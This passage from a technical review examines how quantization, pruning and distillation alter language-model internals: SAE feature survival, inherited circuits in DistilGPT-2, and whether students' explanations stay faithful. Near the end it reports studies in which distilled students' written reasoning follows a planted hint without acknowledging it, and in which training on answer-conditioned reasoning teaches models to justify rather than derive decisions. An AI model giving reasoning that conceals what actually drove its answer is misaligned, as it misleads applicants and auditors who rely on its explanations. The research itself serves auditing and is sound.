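The answers can differ. If compression slightly rotated the "missed payments" direction, the old SAE might miss it while a new one found it. A new SAE would also find mostly different features even if compression had changed nothing, because the features it learns depend on the random seed used in training. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained several SAEs on the same model with different seeds, and only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of the features in one had a close counterpart in another.

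### Quantization

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, avoided this problem by keeping the SAE fixed. Duan ran the original and the quantized model on identical text, passed the activations of both through the same SAE, and calculated a correlation for each feature j:

c(j) = Σ (a(t) − ā)(b(t) − b̄) / √[ Σ (a(t) − ā)² · Σ (b(t) − b̄)² ]

Here a(t) and b(t) are the feature's activations at token t in the original and the quantized model, and ā and b̄ are their averages. A feature counts as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. The text was 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia for the very small Pythia-70M and 500,000 for Gemma-2-2B.

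| Bits | Pythia-70M: features surviving (%) | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity (%) | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving (%) | Gemma-2-2B: features damaged (%) | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 | +1.0 | 99.1 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| 7 | 86.3 | +2.3 | 81.3 | 0.0 | −5.6 |
| 6 | 62.4 | +14.7 | 51.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| 5 | 38.0 | +71.2 | 27.7 | 5.9 | +17.7 |
| 4 | 14.5 | +371.1 | 12.4 | 54.7 | +46.1 |

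At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7 per cent of its features degraded. An engineer who judged by perplexity would have chosen this version over both the 8-bit one and the original. The improvement appeared in all five text samples that Duan tried, so it was not an accident of sampling. When Duan measured perplexity with a longer context, even the 6-bit version's was 3.5 per cent better than the original's.

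However, the original Gemma did badly on this text. Its perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 with the longer context, both very high for a working model. Borobia and colleagues measured 410 for the same model and suspected that the short context was to blame, but Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7 in their experiment. The cause was probably something else in how both studies ran Gemma. Gemma's poor baseline matters because rounding noise can improve poor predictions more easily than good ones. Pythia's perplexity got worse at every step as features were lost, so the mismatch on Gemma, though real, may not be typical.

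#### How bad is the loss at 6 bits?

About half of Gemma's features fell below the 0.9 cut-off at 6 bits, but the median correlation was 0.903, so many of them missed it only narrowly, and none scored below 0.5. On Pythia, lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 raises survival at 6 bits from 62 to 80 per cent. The measure can still miss damage, because a feature that fires at exactly half its former strength everywhere still has a correlation of 1.

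Survival depends heavily on depth. At layer 4 of Pythia, 62.4 per cent of features survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 99.95 per cent at layer 2. Duan presents layer 2 as confirmation of the main result, and survival does fall with fewer bits there too, but only at much lower precision. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and Duan examined Gemma only at layer 12 of 26, so features near the output could survive less often.

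The 4-bit figures are probably too pessimistic for the models people deploy. Duan used round-to-nearest with a single scale for all the weights feeding one output, often more than 2,000, whereas common formats use groups of 128 or fewer. GPTQ and AWQ, which Duan did not test, reduce the error further. Gemma's perplexity also rose 46 per cent at 4 bits, far more than the 10 per cent that Lin and colleagues reported for OPT-6.7B at 3 bits after scaling up its most important weights. No one has yet repeated the experiment with the quantized files that lenders would download.

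#### Which features survive?

Features that activate more strongly are more likely to survive quantization. At 6 bits, 92 per cent of the quarter of Gemma's features with the highest peak activations survived, compared with 5 per cent of the quarter with the lowest. Duan also trained a simple classifier to predict survival from four statistics of the original model, including how often and how strongly each feature fires. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, the classifier ranks the survivor higher 97 per cent of the time on Gemma and 92 per cent on Pythia. An auditor could therefore estimate which features are at risk before quantization.

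Pruning damages mostly the same features as rounding. Duan pruned 16 to 18 per cent of the weights by magnitude, which raised perplexity by roughly as much as 6-bit rounding. Of the features that failed under at least one of the two methods, 86 per cent in Pythia and 79 per cent in Gemma failed under both. If failures under the two methods had been independent, the overlap would have been about 24 per cent for Pythia and 37 per cent for Gemma.

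### Why pruning methods disturb features differently

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain the effect of pruning with a quantity they call perturbation energy. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Pruning changes the weights by ΔW, so the output changes by ΔW·x. For a single output, the average squared change over many texts is

E[ (Σ Δw(i) · x(i))² ] = Σ Σ Δw(i) · Δw(j) · E[ x(i) · x(j) ]

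where the double sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j. The weight changes are the same for every text, so only the products of inputs need averaging. Collecting these averages in a matrix Σ = E[x xᵀ] and adding up all the outputs gives

ε² = E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The diagonal of Σ records how strong each input is on average, and the other entries record which inputs tend to be large together.

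The three best-known pruning methods use different amounts of this information:

- Magnitude pruning minimises tr(ΔW ΔWᵀ), which would be right only if all inputs were equally strong and unrelated.
- Wanda uses the diagonal of Σ, so it accounts for the strength of each input but not for how inputs occur together.
- SparseGPT uses the whole of Σ, though it finds only an approximate minimum.

In the earlier Wanda example, magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.12, which produces a squared error of (0.12 × 5)² = 0.36. Wanda deletes the weight of −0.80, which produces a squared error of only (0.80 × 0.1)² = 0.0064. The squared error from magnitude pruning is therefore about 56 times as large.

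Wanda misestimates the error from deleting weights together when their inputs are correlated. Suppose two inputs of strength 2 are always equal, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.5. Wanda estimates the squared error from deleting each weight as (0.5 × 2)² = 1, or 2 for both. The true error from deleting both is zero, because their contributions always cancel. If both weights were 0.5, Wanda's estimate would still be 2, but the true error would be 4.

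#### From energy to SAE error

The energy also limits how much worse an SAE's reconstruction can become. If y is the original activation, y′ = y + δ is the pruned one and f(y) is the SAE's reconstruction, then

‖y′ − f(y′)‖ ≤ ‖y − f(y)‖ + (1 + L) · ‖δ‖

Pruning moves the target by ‖δ‖ and the SAE's reconstruction by at most L‖δ‖. L is a property of the SAE, so when researchers compare pruning methods with the same SAE, only δ differs.

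The argument has two gaps. It assumes that a small change in the input always causes a small change in the reconstruction, but with JumpReLU, which the main Gemma SAEs use, an activation that crosses the threshold jumps from zero to its full value. The formula also covers only one layer at a time, whereas an SAE that reads the residual stream receives errors from every earlier layer. Gupte and colleagues measured energy in Gemma-2-2B and found it was lowest in the middle layers, where they also found the most damage to the SAEs. They attribute this to errors from earlier layers.

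### Interventions fail while reconstruction looks fine

Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of four models, then ran several tests on the models' published SAEs, which they left unchanged.

The reconstruction score measures how much the model's output changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It is 1 if the output doesn't change and 0 if the reconstruction is as harmful as replacing the activations with zeros.

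Bias removal uses a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut, such as guessing a person's profession from their gender. Researchers switch off the ten features most closely tied to gender and measure how much of the gap to an unbiased classifier this closes.

Selectivity measures how much more switching off one concept's features lowers accuracy on that concept than on others. Suppose switching off the "books" features lowers accuracy by 30 points on book reviews, 5 points on electronics reviews and 1 point on household goods reviews. The average drop on the other two categories is 3 points, so the selectivity score is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27.

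The table gives the averages for the middle layers (9 to 17) of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Model | Reconstruction score | Explained variance | Bias removal | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.964 | 0.778 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
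| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.828 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning lowers the reconstruction score by only 2.5 per cent, but bias removal loses 57 per cent of its effect and selectivity falls by 79 per cent. Even with Wanda, which does not lower the reconstruction score, the losses are 21 and 28 per cent. An expert who switched off the "missed payments" feature in a pruned assistant might see little change and wrongly conclude that the missed payments had not mattered.

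The reconstruction score is insensitive because its zero point is the divergence caused by replacing a layer's activations with zeros, which wrecks the output. If zeroing produces a divergence of 10 and the SAE's reconstruction produces 0.1, the score is 0.99. If pruning tripled the SAE's divergence to 0.3, the score would still be 0.97.

#### Does lower energy mean better features?

Perturbation energy correctly predicts that magnitude pruning, whose measured energy is roughly twice that of the other methods, does the most harm overall. The rest of the ranking is less convincing. On both Gemma models, Wanda did better than SparseGPT on four of the five reconstruction measures, although Gupte and colleagues write that SparseGPT preserves reconstruction best, followed by Wanda. Their claim that magnitude pruning did worst "without exception" is also wrong, since it had the highest bias removal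 of the three methods at layers 13, 22 and 23 of Gemma-2-2B, and the highest selectivity at layers 0, 1, 2 and 5.

In the middle layers, SparseGPT's energy was 20.7 and Wanda's was 21.2, so the theory gives little reason to expect either to do clearly better there. SparseGPT produced the better language model, with a perplexity of 141 against Wanda's 212. As in Duan's experiment, the version with the better perplexity did not have the better-preserved features.

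#### Pruning some layers less than others

Gupte and colleagues think that errors from early layers damage the middle ones, so they tried pruning the early layers less. They removed 20 per cent of the weights in the first layer, raised the share steadily to 60 per cent by the middle of the network, and kept it there for the remaining layers. The average was about 50 per cent. Perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

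This result is promising for the model's predictions, but they did not rerun the SAE tests on these versions, so whether the features benefited is unknown. The evidence that the middle layers are the weak point is also mixed. It holds for Wanda and SparseGPT on most measures, but under magnitude pruning the late layers lost more explained variance than the middle layers (13 per cent compared with 11) and more selectivity (83 per cent compared with 79).

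### Is a new SAE better than the old one?

An earlier paper from the same group, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, examined whether it is worth training a new SAE after pruning. The researchers removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda and compared the original SAE at layer 12 with one they trained on the pruned model. On the residual stream, the new SAE explained 88.3 per cent of the variance and the original explained 86.7 per cent, a small improvement given how much compute it takes to train an SAE.

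They also tested whether an SAE could change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The new SAE did better on all three attributes of cities, and the old one did better on all three attributes of Nobel prize winners. When they repeated the test on the output of the feed-forward stage, the old SAE did better in all six comparisons, scoring 0.55 against 0.19 for a city's country, even though the new SAE reconstructed the activations more accurately. The new SAE may simply have had less training. Pruning a quarter of the old SAE's own weights, which would reduce the compute needed to run it, made little difference on most tests.

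Absorption occurs when a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on the word "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead. The 2025 paper treats a high absorption score as good, while the same group's 2026 paper treats it as bad, which fits the definition better. If lower scores are better, the old SAE did better on the residual stream by average absorbed share (0.11 versus 0.36 for the new SAE) but worse by complete absorption (0.10 versus 0.001).

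Borobia and colleagues also recommend reusing existing SAEs on models pruned with Wanda. In Gemma 3 1B, the published SAE left 1.1 per cent of the variance unexplained before pruning and 2.4 per cent after Wanda had removed half the weights. But the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020, meaning that its next-token predictions were as uncertain as a uniform choice among 34,020 tokens. An SAE can evidently reconstruct the activations of a model that hardly works, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that the SAE's features still explain anything.

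### Do rare features survive best?

Borobia and colleagues make the surprising claim that pruning preserves rare features and destroys common ones. They trained new TopK SAEs on three original models and on pruned versions of them. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

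With 30 per cent of the weights removed, 67 per cent of features in Gemma 3 1B survived Wanda pruning and 52 per cent survived magnitude pruning. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 79 per cent with Wanda and 21 per cent with magnitude pruning. The researchers sorted the original model's features into five groups by how often they fire. In Gemma 3 1B after magnitude pruning, 76 per cent of features in the rarest group survived, compared with 15 per cent in the most frequent group. In 11 of 17 experiments, the survival rate fell with each step from the rarest group to the most frequent.

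Many of the pruned models were badly damaged. Removing 30 per cent of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to 822. Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9, yet it showed the same pattern, with 96 per cent of its rarest features surviving and 57 per cent of its most frequent ones. Severe damage therefore cannot be the only cause of the pattern.

#### A possible artefact of the random seed

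A more serious problem is that the original and pruned models match too well. SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds share at most 4 per cent of their features, yet SAEs trained on an original and a lightly pruned model share 50 to 80 per cent. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning, but it is hard to see why SAEs trained on two different models would share more features than SAEs trained on the same model.

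The most likely explanation is the random seed. The researchers used seed 0 as the reference when comparing models. If both SAEs started from the same random directions, many features could match because they had not moved far during training. This could also explain why rare features survive better. A TopK SAE mainly updates the features that fire, so a rare feature receives fewer updates and stays closer to where it started. Comparing seed 0 on the original model with seed 1 on the pruned model would show how much of the survival remains without a shared starting point.

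#### Are surviving features more important?

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survive matter more to the model's output. They switched off the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured how far the output diverged. In the original Gemma 3, the average divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The two groups differed by no more than 1.2 per cent in any model, and the researchers conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

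The numbers for surviving and lost features are suspiciously similar. To switch off a feature, the researchers replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the output with the untouched model's. Gemma 3's SAE left 37 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the reconstruction alone must have changed the output considerably, whichever feature was removed. This reconstruction error probably accounts for most of the 0.695. Subtracting the change caused by the full reconstruction would isolate the feature's effect. Without this correction, the result doesn't show that surviving and lost features matter equally.

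#### What the quantization results add

Duan's results give the rarity claim some independent support. Features that fired more often were more likely to fail under both 6-bit rounding and magnitude pruning, and a shared starting point cannot explain this because Duan used one fixed SAE. But a feature's peak activation predicted its survival much better than its firing frequency did. Frequent features may fail partly because many of them fire weakly.

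Neither study establishes what would happen to a feature for missed payments. Duan counted only features that fired on more than one in 1,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which left out 83 per cent of Pythia's features and 56 per cent of Gemma's. This probably excluded any feature for missed payments, which encyclopaedia articles seldom mention. Such a feature would fire more often on loan applications, so a lender would learn more by running Duan's test on its own letters.

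### Neurons and factual recall

Researchers have also studied quantized models without using SAEs. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* counted dead neurons, which stay at or near zero for every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, they made up 23.4 per cent of neurons at 16, 8 and 4 bits, to within a tenth of a point. The number of neurons with a large influence on the answer changed more. In the three layers examined, it fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in the 4-bit version of Mistral-7B but rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft. The researchers saw no drastic change that would be a reason to avoid quantization. But these totals could stay the same even if entirely different neurons became influential.

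Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested how well quantized Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters recall facts. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 points at 8 bits and usually by 1 to 3 points at 4 bits. The exception was the 4-bit GPTQ version of the 14-billion-parameter model, which dropped from 73.1 to 25.2 per cent. The same model and method had also done exceptionally badly in the planted-bias test, so a faulty file or setup looks even more likely.

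To find where the facts were lost, Wang, Wang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the probability of the correct answer. They did this for four kinds of fact that the model recalled clearly less well after quantization, such as who someone's father is. The contributions fell most in the last two layers under every quantization method. This fits with errors building up through the network and is another reason to test features near the output as well as in the middle. In the published version (2026), they describe the overall loss of factual recall as modest and greatest in the smaller models.

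## Does a distilled model work the way its teacher does?

A distilled model usually keeps some of its teacher's mechanisms, loses others and depends more heavily on the ones it keeps. In the best-studied pair, GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2, the developers probably copied the surviving parts into the student before distillation began. Researchers know much less about what happens inside a student built from an unrelated network, which starts without copied parts.

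Distillation can make a student model more accurate but less responsive to the document it is given, which is a separate problem for the student's written explanations.

### Matching the parts

A student is a different network from its teacher, so an analyst first has to decide which parts of the student to compare with which parts of the teacher. A bad choice can make two similar networks look unrelated.

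In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with its distilled student DistilGPT-2, which has six layers and about two thirds as many parameters. They used a similarity score called CKA, which is 1 if two layers represent a set of texts in the same way apart from rotation and scaling. The student's sixth and last layer scored only 0.31 against the teacher's sixth layer. When they matched layers by relative depth, so that the two last layers formed a pair, the score for the late layers rose to 0.79.

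They also applied SAEs trained on GPT-2 to the student and measured how well each feature's activations correlated between the two models. The resulting survival score was 0.34 when they paired the two first layers, and nearly zero when they paired the student's first layer with the teacher's second. At matching depths in the middle and at the end of the network, it was about 0.53. An auditor could therefore reuse some of the teacher's labelled features on this student, but only after matching the layers correctly.

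### Activation patching

Two heads can look alike and still have different effects on the answer. Activation patching tests the effect directly, by moving one part's output from one run of a model into another. To find out whether a head in the lender's assistant passes on information about missed payments, an analyst would:

1. Run the model on the letter with "I missed two card payments" and save the output of every head.
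2. Run it on an altered letter of the same length, with "I made two card payments".
3. Run the altered letter again, but replace one head's output with the saved output from the first letter.
4. Measure how far the probability of "decline" moves back towards its value for the first letter.

The result is usually a fraction:

recovery = (p_patched − p_altered) / (p_original − p_altered)

Suppose "decline" has a probability of 0.60 for the original letter, 0.20 for the altered one and 0.50 after patching. Patching restores 0.30 of the 0.40 drop, so the recovery is 0.75. A recovery of zero means that restoring this head alone made no difference.

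Recoveries don't have to add up to 1. If information passes through a chain of heads, patching any one of them may restore most of the effect, because the later heads then receive that information. In ablation, the analyst instead disables a part during a normal run, for example by substituting its average output on altered inputs, and measures how much performance drops. Ablation can understate a part's importance when other heads compensate, as the backup heads did in the small Pythia models.

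### A lost ability: naming the right person

Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied these methods to two tasks for which earlier researchers had traced GPT-2's circuits. The first is the Mary and John task from the Pythia experiments. GPT-2's circuit for it has 26 attention heads. Some early heads detect that one name occurs twice, heads in layers 7 and 8 steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" in layers 9 to 11 copy the other name to the output.

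GPT-2 chose the right name in 94.8 per cent of 1,000 sentences and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing between two names. A model that favours the name that appears more often would make this kind of mistake, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test that explanation. They looked for student heads that might have replaced the name movers. Some had similar attention patterns, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none favoured the right name as the teacher's heads do.

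Faumi and Sumanathilaka stress that aggregate measures miss this failure. That is true of perplexity. The student's was 52 per cent higher than the teacher's on a set of children's stories, but the increase did not show which ability the student had lost. An ordinary test of the task does reveal the failure. If a lender's assistant fell from 95 to 35 per cent accuracy, the lender would reject it without needing to examine its attention heads. Testing whether mechanisms carry over when behaviour does requires a task that the student can still do.

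### A surviving ability: choosing a later year

The second task is such a case. Given "The war lasted from the year 1804 to the year 18", a model should complete the year with a number above 04. GPT-2 did so 94.0 per cent of the time and DistilGPT-2 87.3 per cent. The teacher relies on comparison heads in its late layers, including head 1 of layer 9, which attends to the last two digits of the starting year. In the student, head 1 of layer 4 has almost the same attention pattern as that head (an average correlation of 0.945), and the largest contributions to the answer come from layer 4, rather than from layer 9 as in the teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student actively moved the comparison mechanism into its shallower network.

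The correlation of 0.945 is less remarkable than it seems, because heads in matching layers of these two models generally resemble each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.894 on ordinary stories. The patching results also concern two earlier heads, not the comparison head itself. Their recoveries were 0.52 and 0.47 in the student, compared with 0.61 and 0.56 in the teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they have not verified the whole causal chain in the student.

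*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) supplies part of the missing evidence with a different experiment. It gave the same two models sequences such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", stopping where the next number was due, and found the same pair of heads. It then measured the margin by which each model scored the right number above the last one given. Disabling each model's head cut this margin by 35 per cent in the teacher and 78 per cent in the student. When the head's output was translated directly into vocabulary scores, the right number was among the top five in 87 per cent of cases for the teacher and 97 per cent for the student. So the student's head matters and does much the same job as the teacher's, at least when the model is counting upwards.

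### Rebuilt or inherited?

The teacher's and student's comparison heads are both number 1 in their layers, probably not by coincidence. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that DistilBERT, a student of BERT, started with copies of its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. The model card for Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2* describes a similar training procedure. If Hugging Face copied the same six layers of GPT-2, the student's layer 4 began as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, including the comparison head.

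The student heads that Haskins and Adams identified on two tasks fit this account well. The table shows which teacher head would have started in each position.

| Job in the student | Student's head | Teacher's head copied to that position | Same job in the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | Layer 2, head 4 | Layer 4, head 4 | Yes |
| Moving numbers to the final position | Layer 3, head 11 | Layer 7, head 11 | Yes |
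| Finding the next number | Layer 4, head 1 | Layer 9, head 1 | Yes |
| Attending to the previous token | Layer 2, head 11 | Layer 4, head 11 | Yes |
| Finding an earlier mention of a name | Layer 3, head 10 | Layer 7, head 10 | Yes |
| Moving the right name (weakly) | Layer 5, head 2 | Layer 11, head 2 | Yes |
| Detecting repeated tokens | Layer 0, head 5 | Layer 0, head 5 | Not among the heads listed for this job |

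Six of the seven student heads are in the position where a teacher head with the same function would have been at the start of training. Training therefore probably left most of these heads in place and adjusted them, so "active remapping" is a misleading description.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka explain their two results by proposing that a circuit survives if its computation fits within the student's depth. Inheritance also weakens this explanation, because both circuits depend on heads in the teacher's layers 9 to 11, and the student would have received copies of two of those layers. The name task may need more consecutive steps, but this hasn't been tested. On that task, they also chose which student heads to patch by matching the teacher's layer and head numbers. Outside layer 0, those student heads would have started as copies of different teacher heads, so the weak effects they found are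 little evidence of what the student kept.

One result fits the inheritance account poorly. In the year task, head 5 of layer 1 had nearly as much effect in the student as in the teacher, although the student's layer 1 would have started as a copy of the teacher's layer 2. Training a second student from random weights, with the same teacher and text, would show whether distillation alone can produce a comparison head.

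If the lender's supplier made the student by removing layers from the teacher and then distilling, an expert has good reason to look for the teacher's circuits at the corresponding positions in the student. A student from a different model family that was only trained to imitate the teacher's text has no corresponding positions.

### Fewer parts, each with more work

To find the circuit for number sequences, Haskins and Adams disabled heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time and included in the circuit those whose removal reduced the margin by at least 20 per cent. Each model retained about 80 per cent of its margin when only the circuit was working, and the margin fell below zero in both models when only the circuit was disabled.

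The student's circuit was much smaller than the teacher's. The clearest difference was that it had no counterpart to a head in the teacher's layer 1 that keeps track of earlier numbers and repeated words. That head accounted for 28 per cent of the teacher's margin. The student also lacked a feed-forward block in layer 8 that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number, and its absence helped the student. Under the copying scheme above, the student would not have received either layer, so distillation may not have selected these parts for removal.

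Haskins and Adams also argue that the student merged two of the teacher's feed-forward blocks into one. The student's layer 4 block resembles the teacher's blocks in layers 9 and 10, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and the right number emerges at that point in both models. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because two blocks that work on the same problem in neighbouring layers would resemble each other to some extent anyway.

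The strongest finding is that the student depends more on its remaining heads. The last two columns convert the reported percentages into points, using margins of 6.12 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student.

| Disabled head | Teacher's margin lost (%) | Student's margin lost (%) | Teacher's loss in points | Student's loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | 33 | 88 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
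| Moving numbers to the final position | 42 | 73 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Finding the next number | 35 | 78 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The difference is much smaller when measured in points, and it almost disappears for the second head. Much of the student's apparent fragility comes from its smaller starting margin.

The pattern recurs in larger models. The developers of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B kept 16 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then used distillation on 94 billion tokens. Disabling one part of the Llama teacher reduced the margin by 0.8 per cent on average, compared with 2.2 per cent in the student. The average reduction was 3.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 12.2 per cent in DistilGPT-2. Halving the number of parts would double the average if their total influence stayed the same, but both increases were larger than that. Haskins and Adams infer that students will cope less well with unusual inputs, but their experiments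 disabled parts of the network and did not test such inputs.

#### A score for alignment

Tracing circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic score. Each teacher part is paired with the most similar student part, and the score averages

S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

over all the pairs. S is the similarity of the two parts' activations, and I_T and I_S are their influence on the task, scaled so that the most influential part of each model has a value of 1.

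The score was 0.978 for the Llama pair and 0.945 for the GPT-2 pair on number sequences. But the GPT-2 pair also scored 0.918 on the name task, which the student cannot do, and 0.940 on sequences of number words, where the student also preferred the wrong answer. This is probably because most parts of a network have little influence on any given task. If 95 of 100 pairs of parts have no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95, they contribute 0.90 to the score, however similar the five influential pairs are. A lender therefore could not take a score above 0.9 as evidence that the student reaches decisions the way its teacher does.

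### Which combinations of words matter?

Another approach avoids matching internal parts by comparing how the two models respond to combinations of input words. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, split a model's output score into interactions. The interaction of two words is the effect they have together beyond their separate effects:

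I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither)

Here v is the model's score when only the named words are visible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "decline" is 0.2 with neither "never" nor "missed", 0.2 with "never" alone, 1.0 with "missed" alone and 0.1 with both. The interaction is 0.1 − 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.2 = −0.9, because "never" cancels the effect of "missed". Larger sets of words follow the same principle:

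I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of the set S. A text of n words has 2ⁿ − 1 interactions, and together with the score for an empty text they add up exactly to the model's score.

Wang, Qin and colleagues used six methods to distill students from GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA teachers with up to 13 billion parameters. After distillation, the students relied on fewer strong interactions, and most of the interactions that weakened involved many words. Ordinary fine-tuning did not have as strong an effect.

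They then took the strongest 10 per cent of interactions in the teacher and in the student and counted how many were the same. Two random selections would share 10 per cent. The smallest student in each family shared 20 to 22 per cent with its teacher before distillation and 21 to 32 per cent afterwards, depending on the model and the method. The highest overlap, 32 per cent, was between a LLaMA student with 7 billion parameters and a teacher with 13 billion.

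This suggests that students imitate their teachers' answers but combine words rather differently. The measured overlap is probably too low, because when most interactions are close to zero, even the top 10 per cent can include many tiny ones whose order is largely noise. Comparing two teachers trained from different random seeds would show how much overlap to expect from equally capable models.

Losing complex interactions is not necessarily harmful. Wang, Qin and colleagues regard most of them as noise, and student models that suppressed more of them wrote better answers. But some decisions depend on several words at once. A model that drops the combination of "never", "missed" and "except" would misread "I have never missed a payment except during my illness", and the average quality of its answers might not reveal the mistake.

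### Teaching a student to explain itself

A developer can also train a student on the teacher's explanations. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this. The teacher was LLaMA-2-13B, and the students were two of Google's T5 models, with 220 million and 770 million parameters. The task was to answer common-sense questions with five possible answers each, with 9,741 questions for training and 1,221 for testing.

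In multitask training, the student learns both to answer the question and to explain it, and a label in the prompt tells it which to do. In counterfactual training, it learns to answer correctly when it sees only the question, and to give a particular wrong answer when it also sees an explanation supporting that answer. Hendriks and colleagues also combined the two methods, with and without an extra step in which the teacher criticised and rewrote its own explanations.

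Multitask training produced more accurate students than counterfactual training, by 12.7 points for the smaller model and 6.2 for the larger. Then 117 people rated explanations from four kinds of student on plausibility, understandability, completeness, satisfaction and contrastiveness (whether the explanation shows why this answer is better than the others). Each person rated 12 explanations, all for questions the student had answered correctly, on a five-point scale.

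| Training method | Average quality compared with counterfactual training |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual only | 4.04 (baseline) |
| Multitask only | +0.14 |
| Both | +0.11 (not significant at the 5 per cent level) |
| Both, with rewritten explanations | +0.28 |

Rewriting improved completeness and contrastiveness the most, but it lowered the larger student's accuracy by 2.2 points. All the differences in quality are small. The raters did not judge the teacher's explanations, so the study can rank distillation methods but cannot show whether distillation made explanations better or worse.

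The ratings measure how plausible the explanations are, and the training method that produces the most plausible explanations is not obviously the one that produces the most faithful ones. Under multitask training, the student learns to answer and to explain as separate tasks, so the explanation doesn't have to match whatever produced the answer. Counterfactual training ties the answer to the explanation by requiring a different explanation to produce a different answer. It received the lowest ratings, but people could not have seen this advantage by reading a finished explanation.

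The teacher in this study also had the correct answer when it wrote each explanation. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students trained on reasoning written with the answer in view scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics test than students whose teacher had worked without it. Most of the drop came from reasoning that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. A lender that showed a teacher model past letters together with the officers' decisions could likewise train its student to justify decisions instead of deriving them.

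### Is a student's written reasoning as faithful?

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual way to distill a reasoning model. The teacher writes out its reasoning for many questions, the developer discards the reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and the student trains on the rest. This filter doesn't check whether the reasoning led to the answer.

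Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested three students of DeepSeek-R1 on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each model for an answer before and after it wrote its reasoning. The students changed their answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and 25 per cent for ordinary chat models. The students' confidence in their final answer often jumped only near the end of the reasoning. Their reasoning therefore seems to influence the answer much more than other models' reasoning does, although part of the difference is due to the students being less certain to begin with.

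Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran the planted-bias test on these models. In the two smaller students, the written reasoning often led step by step to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Such reasoning would pass a test that plants a mistake in it, because the answer depends on the steps, but it would not show an applicant what had prompted those steps.

The study did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself, whose results in earlier studies depended heavily on the hints and the scoring. A fair comparison would give teacher and student the same questions and hints.

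Two other studies of how closely students resemble their teachers had mixed results. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) examined which sentences in a model's reasoning receive the most attention. After a small Llama model was trained on a 7-billion-parameter teacher's reasoning, its agreement with the teacher on one measure rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Most of that agreement existed before distillation, and attention is weak evidence of what determines an answer. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how models and people respond to harder problems. The correlation with people was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 for the students' base models and 0.34 for the students. The students' patterns were no closer to R1's than the base models' were, so the students may have learned the style of the reasoning without its sensitivity to difficulty.

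### Does the student still read the document?

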